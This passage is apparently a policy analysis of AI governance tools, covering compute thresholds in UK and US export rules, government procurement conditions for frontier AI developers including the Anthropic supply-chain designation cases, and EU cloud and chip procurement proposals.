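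The main British threshold and the new American one happen to correspond to H100 installations of almost the same size. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 servers, holding 760 chips, need about 0.97 megawatts.

| Threshold | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026 | 759 | 12 million | 0.97 MW |
| UK bill, main threshold | about 780 | 12.4 million | 1 MW |
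| UK bill, own-use data centres | about 7,800 | 124 million | 10 MW |
| Executive Order 14110 | about 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 129 MW |

The two thresholds no longer match for newer hardware. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them cross the American threshold. They fit in 42 servers drawing about 0.6 megawatts, well below the British threshold. As chips become more efficient, a fixed electrical threshold exempts more computing power.

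A small data centre can also have important customers. An amendment proposed by Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, and listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom, the communications regulator, judged that an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. Ofcom would have to consider in particular the site's customers and its connections to essential services. A half-megawatt data centre that ran ambulance dispatch for a large city could qualify.

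This resembles the European Commission's power to designate AI models below 10^25 operations, and it creates similar uncertainty. An owner can look up a site's load but cannot predict how Ofcom will judge its customers. A drafter can reduce the uncertainty by requiring notice and starting the duties only after designation. Even then, the amendment would not be a good way to find dangerous AI development, because designation depends on the damage an incident at the site would cause. A small data centre training a risky model might have no critical customers.

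### Linked sites

The largest AI clusters are outgrowing single buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google intends to treat a whole campus as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect clusters in different regions. Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data centre. An owner with 60,000 H100s at each of two connected sites, or 120,000 in total, would not have had to report them if computing capacity was measured in 16-bit operations.

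The 2026 rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that are connected physically or digitally and operate as a single pooled resource. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two such sites, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies.

Law firms already paraphrase the definition differently. In Morrison Foerster's version, linked sites share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or" instead. If all three are required, an operator might avoid aggregation by sharing work between two sites but keeping their data separate. If any one is enough, two sites that only back up each other's files might count as linked.

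A minimum network speed between sites would exclude ordinary backups, but operators could run their links just below it. It would also miss sites that together serve millions of users, because serving a finished model needs much less communication between sites than training does. A speed test therefore suits a rule about training, while a rule about total access works better if it adds up everything the customer can use.

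Even a perfect definition of linked sites misses a customer who rents from several unconnected providers. Someone who rents 700 H100s from each of five companies has about 55 million TPP, though no single provider exceeds the threshold. Counting by customer would fix this, but a provider cannot see its competitors' contracts. The customer would have to declare the total, or the regulator would have to collect figures from every provider and match them.

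### Customers who share chips

The new American threshold counts the computing power provided to restricted companies, so it does not cover a large data centre with no such customers. It is less clear whether the computing power provided to several restricted customers is added together. National Law Review (2026) describes access provided to "a company", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would have about 6.3 million TPP individually and 12.7 million combined. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. A statute should specify whether unrelated customers are counted together.

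TPP also doesn't account for how long chips are used. Suppose one customer rents 1,520 H100s for one day a week and another rents 700 all week. Only the first exceeds the threshold, but the second gets more than three times as much computing done. A limit on TPP-hours per month would treat them more sensibly, although the provider would know the total only after the customer had used it. A law could limit both TPP and monthly TPP-hours.

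Cloud providers often let customers draw on the same pool of idle chips. If three customers share a pool of 800 chips and each may use all of them, the law could attribute 800 chips to each customer or count only what each one used. Counting the maximum settles the number in advance but counts the same chips three times. The 2026 rule does not define "remote access", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, so providers have less guidance on such arrangements than they might want.

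A percentage test can catch small dedicated facilities that an absolute threshold misses, but it can miss large tenants in even larger facilities. Holland & Knight describes an existing control that, on Commerce's reading, covers hardware exported for a data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half the total compute. A customer using 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s would meet that test while staying below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A customer using 1,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s would exceed the TPP threshold but not meet the percentage test, because it uses only a tenth of the site.

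Drafters also need to decide whether a threshold should depend on ownership. In guidance on the rescinded 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that different companies may own the building, own the chips and use the computing power. One provision of that rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". This wording prevents a company from lowering its count by spreading chips among subsidiaries, but it doesn't cover a tenant that owns no chips.

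The 2026 threshold is instead based on access to chips, including access through intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, it can even cover a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. Its weakness is that a provider may know who rents its chips but not whom that customer works for.

### New chips and number formats

A threshold of "750 chips" would treat 750 B200s the same as 750 H100s, although the newer B200s are more than twice as fast. A threshold set in aggregate TPP accounts for that difference. As chips get faster, however, a fixed TPP threshold covers smaller and cheaper installations, so a drafter who wants to keep small businesses out of scope needs a way to raise it.

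Some new chips gain most of their speed from calculating with very short numbers. Nvidia's B300 can perform about 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 54,000, compared with only 36,000 for 16-bit operations. The highest result across bit lengths counts, so 223 B300s cross the American line with two-thirds of the H100 cluster's 16-bit speed. A law could fix the bit length at 16, which would make training capacity easier to compare but understate the speed of chips designed to run finished models in 4-bit arithmetic.

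### Consumer chips and designs just below the line

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285. Around 2,270 of them add up to 12,000,000, but they would be much worse than 759 H100s at training a large model because they lack the fast links between chips. Export controls partly address this problem by treating chips "designed or marketed" for data centres differently from other chips. That wording spares many gaming products, but the seller controls the marketing, and a buyer can still put gaming cards into servers. Morrison Foerster explains that Commerce now presumes some advanced chips are data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

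The aggregate threshold also depends on the limits for individual chips. National Law Review lists the covered products by export classification, so the rule would not cover a data centre built entirely from chips outside those classes, whatever its combined speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, had a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower control threshold of 2,400. Commerce eventually told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

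Chip designers had exploited an earlier limit in the same way. The October 2022 controls included a threshold for the speed of connections between chips, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same 16-bit speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) says that Commerce replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density in 2023. Commerce also created a "gray zone" in which exporters of chips just below the new limits might have to notify the government first. Notification gives officials time to react to a new design, but it helps only if they can assess the chip before large shipments leave.

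Data-centre operators can stay below a threshold more easily than chip designers, since they need only stop adding chips at 750 H100s. The 2026 rule also covers later changes in use, so an operator that starts with 700 chips for a restricted customer cannot add another 100 without a licence.

A reporting threshold set below the limit would show officials who was approaching it. According to JD Supra, one exception in the rescinded 2025 rule required notice of any shipment of at least 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s, and capped the total per calendar year. A supplier could have avoided the notice by sending 190 H100s at a time, but each shipment would still have counted towards the annual cap.

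## Using government contracts to bind AI developers

Purchasing rules are often the quickest legal vehicle once a drafter has chosen a trigger, because a government can decide what it will buy without regulating the whole market. A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier or product must meet before a public body may buy. For an AI developer that meets the trigger, this might be a safety test or a regular report.

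### From trigger to contract

Suppose a government wants outsiders to test the strongest models of every developer above a certain level of compute or spending. Its purchasing authority writes a clause and instructs contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, to include it whenever they buy AI services. Each bidder declares whether the developer is above that level and, if so, supplies an approved evaluator's report on the model. The officer cannot award the contract without that report. After signing, the developer must submit major new versions for testing, and the agency can end the contract if the developer does not.

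The drafter also has to decide whether developers must report their own results, complete an outside test or pass one. Reporting leaves the buying agency to judge the results. Completing a test shows only that the test was run. A duty to pass is the strongest option, but it needs a pass mark and an official with the authority to apply it.

A contract condition can favour some bidders without excluding the others. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, distinguishes a floor, which every bidder must meet, from a discriminator, which only improves a bidder's rating. If an evaluated model earns five extra points out of 100, a developer that loses by three points with an unevaluated model has a good reason to get it evaluated before the next competition. Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, argues that discriminators are often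 more powerful at first, because suppliers change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate.

Many developers never sign a government contract. Agencies get their models through a cloud platform or another company's software, so the clause has to "flow down", meaning the main contractor must impose it on its suppliers. The US Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even when a clause doesn't require this, contractors tend to pass its terms on, because they can be liable for false certifications if a supplier doesn't comply.

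### The case for using contracts

Supporters note that the government already has the power to choose its suppliers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls procurement one of the more enforceable tools available, because the government fully controls it and needs no new authority to use it. Agencies can also act quickly because, as Tillipman explains, they can turn a preference into a contract term without waiting for a statute or a government-wide regulation.

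The American government is also a very large customer. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year. Companies that change their processes to satisfy the government often apply the changes to their commercial business too. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate federal version, and other large buyers began asking for the same accessibility paperwork.

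A procurement condition does not require a general licensing law. A developer that fails the test loses only the government's business and can still release its model to everyone else. This makes the condition easier to defend to legislators who oppose licensing, but it also limits what the condition can achieve.

The federal government has less leverage over AI developers than the size of its budget suggests. In 2022, AI contracts came to $3.3 billion, less than half of one per cent of the total. The sums have grown since, but a developer will weigh the burden of complying with the condition against the AI contracts it can realistically win, and perhaps the prestige of winning them.

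### Two proposals from 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed such a condition in a letter to President Trump on 11 May. Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, that the White House was then working out how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks easier. OpenAI included a different version in its June blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan reproduces.

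| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Large developers, by compute spending or AI revenue | "Frontier AI systems", with no threshold |
| Requires | A completed pre-release evaluation and a "greenlight" for release | A "recognized safety evaluation" |
| Otherwise bars | Federal contracts | Use on government-owned systems and devices; purchase of products that rely on the model in sensitive settings |
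| Further duties outside procurement | Reports under the Defense Production Act; later, an enforcement office in the Commerce Department | A compulsory government evaluation before public release |

Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers to cover developers rather than individual models because a system's abilities also depend on the compute and software around the model. The evaluation would test whether a system can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models, would develop the methods.

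The letter leaves two matters for a drafter to settle. It gives CAISI at least an advisory role but does not name the official who would grant the greenlight. It also does not specify what happens to a developer's other products when one model fails. Suppose a company already sells the government an approved model, and its next model fails the cyberattack test. Godoy describes the proposal as requiring companies to pass the review to be eligible for contracts, which might mean agencies have to stop buying the approved model too. If the condition applies to each model separately, they could keep it. A company-wide condition gives the developer a stronger incentive but deprives agencies of a tool that has passed.

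OpenAI's version covers use as well as purchase, so it also applies to a model that an official downloads for free. It would have evaluators test the system as agencies use it, including its safeguards. The wording requires the developer to undergo a test but not to pass it, so a model could perform badly and still satisfy the requirement.

The gate could also conflict with another part of OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release but could not block them. If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public could then buy a model that agencies could not, because CAISI had not finished evaluating it. An agency that needed the model would press for a waiver, so the drafter should decide in advance who may grant one and for how long.

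### The tests and auditors that must come first

Khan finds OpenAI's purchasing rule reasonable in itself but argues that it depends on agreed evaluations and a sizeable pool of auditors qualified to examine frontier developers, neither of which exists yet. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan considers even the tests for cyberattack and weapons capabilities unsettled. Until someone decides which evaluations count as "recognized", contracting officers cannot apply the rule consistently.

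The gate might also favour established companies. If only a few developers have access to a recognised evaluator, the government would in effect have to buy from a few incumbents. A start-up with a safe model could lose a contract while waiting to be evaluated.

Khan's objection is strongest against requiring models to pass an assessment. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A first version of the gate could therefore require a CAISI assessment and disclosure of the results to the buying agency. The government could add pass marks in each area once evaluators agreed on a method.

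The small number of developers also helps. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker and more independent than building a private auditing industry. But CAISI would need enough specialists, and it competes with the labs to hire them. For missed deadlines, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A purchasing rule could similarly grant temporary approval for low-risk uses to any developer that had applied on time.

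### Lessons from cybersecurity contracts

Schoemaker's history of American cybersecurity rules, which runs to early 2024, shows what happens when contract requirements come before reliable checks. The Defense Department at first let suppliers declare that they met its security requirements. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had failed to meet many of them, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 per cent claimed to comply on the basis of self-assessment, but only 13 per cent met the minimum requirements.

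The Pentagon then proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which would have made most suppliers undergo an on-site audit before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden and to the power the plan gave private auditors. After about 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of companies needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It estimated that certification would cost each company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for self-assessment.

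Schoemaker concluded that governments should reserve audits for the riskiest systems. Auditing five frontier developers would be more manageable than auditing 78,000 companies. But the number of audits would grow again if every software firm that built a product on a frontier model needed its own. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, suggests a way to avoid this. An outside auditor examines the service, the government decides whether to approve it, and agencies can rely on that assessment. Similarly, a drafter could let all resellers rely on one evaluation of a model, provided they had not removed or changed its safeguards.

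Staff training also lagged behind the rules. Cybersecurity requirements became compulsory for suppliers in 2017, but the Defense Department did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020. Purchasing rules are therefore slower than they seem, because an agency can add a clause within weeks but still take years to learn whether suppliers obey it.

### The June 2026 order and its voluntary tests

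President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary tests for frontier models. A developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing or preclearance system.

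This is a true capability trigger, but the test is secret, so developers cannot see the threshold or predict whether it will apply to them. Under California's law, they can make that prediction by adding up their compute.

Tillipman argues that government purchasing can pressure developers to take part in the order's voluntary evaluations. The large developers already supply the government and want more of its business. Most agencies cannot judge a model's cyber capabilities themselves, so an official assessment is a useful credential. An agency might rate evaluated models more highly, and contractors might then ask their own AI suppliers for the same evidence. If enough agencies favored evaluated models, a developer that had never taken part would struggle to sell to any of them. A later regulation or statute could make the practice compulsory.

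In March 2026, before the order, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal agencies test and adopt AI. The order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Tillipman's account was a forecast based on how earlier programmes had become requirements. FedRAMP, for instance, began as White House guidance and became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies before Congress wrote it into law. The main civilian AI purchasing clause, which took effect in October, does not yet follow that pattern. Whether it applies depends on the product and the data involved, regardless of whether the NSA has designated the model.

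Secrecy makes the process hard to check. Fortune (2026) found few details available when the framework was announced in August. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the White House to publish it. A company that loses a contract can challenge the published terms and the scoring, but may not be able to challenge the benchmark behind them. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise train for them. The proposed remedy is for CAISI to publish the general method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA contributes classified details in a confidential annex.

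### Developers and models that contracts miss

A developer can avoid a procurement condition by giving up the government as a customer. Tillipman observes that established contractors rarely do this and prefer to fight over the terms. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a frontier developer may accept the loss. In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. When the Pentagon later demanded terms that Anthropic would not accept, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

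The condition has even less influence over companies with no government business to lose. A start-up with nothing to sell yet, or a Chinese developer with little prospect of winning American federal contracts, could train a model far above the trigger without the condition affecting it.

Some models also fall outside the contracts because the government never buys them. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users whose safeguards and usage rules differ from those of the commercial versions. Evaluating the government versions would not establish how safe the commercial ones are. A developer might also keep its strongest model for its own research and sell agencies a weaker one.

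A company-wide condition narrows this gap. It could require a company that sells any AI to the government to test every model above the trigger, including models it uses only internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants developers to report serious incidents whether or not they have released the model involved, and cites the unauthorised access to Mythos as an example of why checks before release are not enough.

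Timing creates another loophole. If the contract requires only that someone has tested the model by the time of sale, a developer can release it to the public first and have it tested months later. A condition meant to encourage testing before release has to require explicitly that the test come first. It should also specify whether a developer that missed the deadline can ever qualify, since a permanent ban would leave that developer with no reason to have the model tested.

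### How far presidential purchasing power extends

Congress can write a purchasing condition into law. A president acting alone usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets presidents set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington required a close connection between the president's condition and economy and efficiency in purchasing.

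The Covid-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors tested how far a president can regulate through contracts. President Biden issued it in September 2021, and the administration argued that vaccinated workforces would lose less time to illness and complete their contracts more efficiently. Federal appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate at a preliminary stage, unwilling to read a law about purchasing as a power over the health decisions of contractors' employees. The Ninth Circuit sided with the government in April 2023 but vacated its decision after Biden withdrew the mandate in May, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

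AI conditions would vary in how well they survived the same challenge:

- A test of the model that the agency is buying has a direct link to efficient purchasing, because a faulty model can leak data or produce work that staff have to redo.
- A test of the supplier's other models has a weaker link. The government could argue that poor security in one part of a company threatens the products it buys from another.
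- A rule that suppliers may not release any model to the public without approval looks most like the vaccine mandate, since it concerns the supplier's conduct outside the contract.

The greenlight proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation could come close to the last of these if it applied to models the government did not intend to buy. A cautious president would begin with the products agencies use, publish evidence of the costs that testing avoids, and ask Congress for anything wider. The company-wide condition would do the most to close the gap for unsold models, but it also has the greatest need for a statute.

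### Changes of administration

Purchasing policy can also change quickly under a new president. In March 2024 the Biden administration's budget office told agencies to require risk management for AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration has since issued its own guidance, including a December 2025 memorandum that Hickok (2026) describes as promoting neutral AI while letting suppliers evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts little scrutiny. A developer that had prepared for the first set of conditions would have faced different ones within two years.

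Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its May letter that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and urged Congress to put the testing system into law. Tillipman is more confident that federal risk programmes outlast the governments that start them. They may differ because Tillipman's two examples, FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, lasted long enough to be written into a statute and formal acquisition rules. An AI testing condition that remained in a memorandum would not have that protection.

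### A draft clause that would have weakened safeguards

Officials can use a contract to demand fewer safeguards as easily as more. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published a draft AI clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose" for the life of the contract. It would also have barred the AI system from refusing a request on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

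Suppose a developer prohibited customers from using its model to profile people from their social media posts. If an agency could lawfully do this profiling, the developer could not have relied on its policy to stop it. The draft did not require developers to retrain their models or alter the weights, so the model might still have refused if it had learned to do so in training. But the developer would probably have had to remove a separate filter that enforced its policy.

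The civil-society groups CDT, EFF, the Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) warned that the draft would force suppliers to remove safeguards and would deter responsible companies from government work. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected too, supporting the use of contracts to require safety tests but opposing their use to override suppliers' restrictions.

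GSA retreated in stages. According to EPIC, a revised draft in June removed the requirement to produce outputs for all lawful purposes but kept the contested "unbiased AI principles". The final clause, which Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) dates to 28 September, replaced those principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. It took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from the normal purchasing regulations that GSA can apply at once. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with public comment.

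The final clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It has some safety value because suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, and the government can test models for safety and suspend their use at any time. But the clause takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Developers therefore have to check each of their usage restrictions against it.

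### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon went beyond contract terms and threatened to use other legal powers against an AI developer. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

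Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
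| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Anthropic's control over the model | No access to Claude Gov once deployed | Could influence the model through training and updates |
| Free-speech claim | Government had retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | Claim rejected |

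In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. It objected to the wider penalties, which extended to contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic. The court also found that the government had denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond before imposing the penalties.

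The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of the risk. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the court rejected Anthropic's argument that the statute required malicious intent and cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. Every AI developer trains its own models and most can update them, so a future government could try the same argument against other companies.

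Because the rulings concern different statutes, Anthropic's victory in California does not cancel the designation upheld in Washington. Contractors that use its models in federal work remain at risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive.

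A procurement statute could limit such disputes by making the loss of the contract the only penalty for refusing its terms. Any wider exclusion would require separate evidence of a security threat and a chance for the company to respond first. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a further protection in its May letter, while both cases were pending. An agency's reviewers would have to withdraw from evaluating a developer's models if the agency was suing that developer or was in a contract dispute with it.

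## Setting requirements for the chips and cloud services governments buy

A purchasing rule can also set conditions on the product itself. A ministry that rents computing power could require chips from trusted countries, chips with particular security features, or a cloud company that no foreign government can order to cut off the service. Because such a rule doesn't apply to the supplier's other products, it avoids most of the legal problems with company-wide conditions, but it can also influence less of the industry.

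Origin rules keep out suppliers that a government distrusts or depends on too heavily. Security rules require features, such as a casing that detects tampering, that make a chip harder to abuse regardless of who made it. Control rules concern who owns, staffs and maintains a cloud service. None of these rules depends on how much AI development the hardware could support, so a drafter who cares about that has to add a compute trigger.

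### Who controls the cloud service

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is mainly about control. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and set the minimum level that each public body may buy. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text.

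The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, of which these are the main ones:

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | No general rule on location or nationality | State-of-the-art cybersecurity |
| 2 | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign interference | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | Full list of components; audits of security-relevant foreign code; a plan for replacing it |
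| 3 | Barred, except from countries the Commission approves | In the EU; EU citizens | As level 2 |
| 4 | Barred | In the EU; EU citizens | No foreign control over how components develop |

All four levels generally require customer data to stay inside the EU, although a public body can agree otherwise at the first three. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies may not train AI systems on the data the service generates.

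A provider can assess itself for level 1. For the higher levels it must pay for an independent audit and have the result reviewed every year. After the audit, the national authority has 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other member states have another 60 to object. Recognition therefore takes about four months if nobody asks questions. If the authorities disagree, the Commission can decide.

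An American-owned cloud company could reach level 2 by showing that its parent cannot read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the company apply foreign sanctions. For level 3, the Commission would first have to approve the United States as an associated country. The conditions include having no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service and not impeding the supply of state-of-the-art technology. American sanctions law and chip export controls could count against approval.

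The draft also contains a mistake that affects this exception. The annex refers to approvals under Article 19, which covers self-assessment for level 1, but the power to approve countries is in Article 18.

### Which public bodies need which level

Member states would assess the risks within a year after the Act enters into force and then every two years. They would list the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order in defence, policing, justice and critical sectors such as energy and health. For each activity, they would choose level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state obtained it or the service stopped.

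Public bodies whose work is not on the list would need at least level 1. A town library could therefore use an American-owned service that met the basic criteria, while a police evidence archive might need level 3. A police force that had to change provider because of the new assessment would have up to 12 months to move. The European Commission could override a member state that had chosen too low a level.

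Buyers could depart from these minimums only if no recognised service meets the need, a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or compliance would cost disproportionately more. Buyers might use these exceptions often at first, because the levels are new and some require services that European companies do not yet offer.

The most demanding level would apply to few purchases. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* repeats a Financial Times estimate that the most critical tier, which includes defence, makes up about 1 per cent of the public procurement market.

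The Act could later extend to private companies. At first, companies in highly critical sectors could choose to carry out similar assessments. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives energy, transport, banking and healthcare as examples of these sectors. Under Article 31, the Commission could then make the assessments compulsory by delegated act and specify what companies must do about the risks. A bank might have to arrange a second cloud provider. The article does not automatically impose the four levels on private buyers.

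### Chips inside a sovereign cloud

The annex expressly excludes hardware from the assurance criteria, so a level 4 service could in principle run on American chips, although Grosswald describes the most critical tier as effectively requiring European-made hardware.

In practice, the software rules might keep many of those chips out. An AI chip needs low-level code, called drivers and firmware, to work, and Nvidia writes and maintains most of this code for its own products. At level 4, the provider must show that no foreign company controls the design and maintenance of its software components. If auditors apply that test to chip drivers, a service running on Nvidia hardware could fail even though the hardware is exempt. Europe has few alternatives, because it depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips. A defence ministry that wanted a large AI model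 on a level 4 cloud would probably need an exception.

The annex also creates a problem for governing AI through chips. From level 2 upwards, providers must block remote features in foreign software that could materially disrupt a device. Some hardware-enabled mechanisms would do this by letting a manufacturer or government limit a chip remotely. A feature that only reports the chip's identity or location would fit the rule better, since it cannot switch anything off. But its reports might count as telemetry, which has to stay in the EU unless the public body agrees otherwise. A location check that sent its results to a server in California could therefore breach the data rules.

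A drafter who wants both sovereignty and verification could require a European body to operate the checking servers and hold the keys. Buyers might accept this more readily than a system controlled by the chip's manufacturer, and the provider could show auditors that no foreign government had access.

### The cost of the assurance levels

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that the Commission's internal review board rejected the impact assessment twice before approving it. The Board first found that the assessment had not clearly defined "sovereign" services and that its benefit-cost ratios were "not plausible". Its second opinion criticised missing transition costs, overestimated benefits and apparent overlaps with other legislation.

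The third opinion was positive but still asked for a fuller account of migration costs. It also questioned the assumed share of public uses that would need each level, which strongly affects the total. If a country put half its public services at level 3 instead of a tenth, five times as many would have to find a provider that was free of foreign control or came from an approved country.

The Act may still be a good idea, but these objections make it a risky place to add new AI safety duties. The costs of the existing requirements are uncertain, and a compute trigger would add a second purpose that the assessment was not designed to measure.

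### Declarations about where chips come from

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on the same day, deals with semiconductor supply. Under Article 30, public buyers in critical sectors could ask bidders for a "security of supply declaration" for the chips in the equipment they offer. The declaration would outline the companies that supplied the chips, the proportion of them that are "domestic", and the bidder's plans for coping with a shortage, such as using a second supplier.

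Suppose a hospital is buying a system that analyses scans, and a bidder's declaration shows that all the processors come from one factory and that the bidder has no alternative source. The hospital could then make a second source a contract condition, provided it had announced this in the tender documents.

Article 30 leaves the choice to the buyer. Article 31 would let the Commission recommend action when it finds a supply risk and, if the risk persists, make declarations compulsory for particular kinds of equipment. Buyers could still opt out if, for example, meeting the requirements cost too much. They could presume that an extra cost was disproportionate if it exceeded 25 per cent of the tender's value, or €2.5 million on a €10 million tender.

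"Domestic" here includes companies owned and controlled by firms from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea belong to that agreement, but China does not. A server containing chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could have an entirely "domestic" supply chain. The definition makes sense if the aim is to avoid relying on unfriendly suppliers, but it does little to bring chipmaking to Europe.

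Buyers also cannot use the declaration to demand secure chips. The European Commission excludes cybersecurity risks from the declaration's scope and leaves them to other EU laws. A buyer who wants tamper protection would have to require it in the technical specification, under ordinary procurement rules.

### The American rule on Chinese-made chips

The American counterpart, section 5949 of the defence authorization act for 2023, prohibits federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT and YMTC) or their affiliates. The body that writes federal purchasing rules published its proposed regulation on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. The prohibition starts on 23 December 2027, five years after the law passed.

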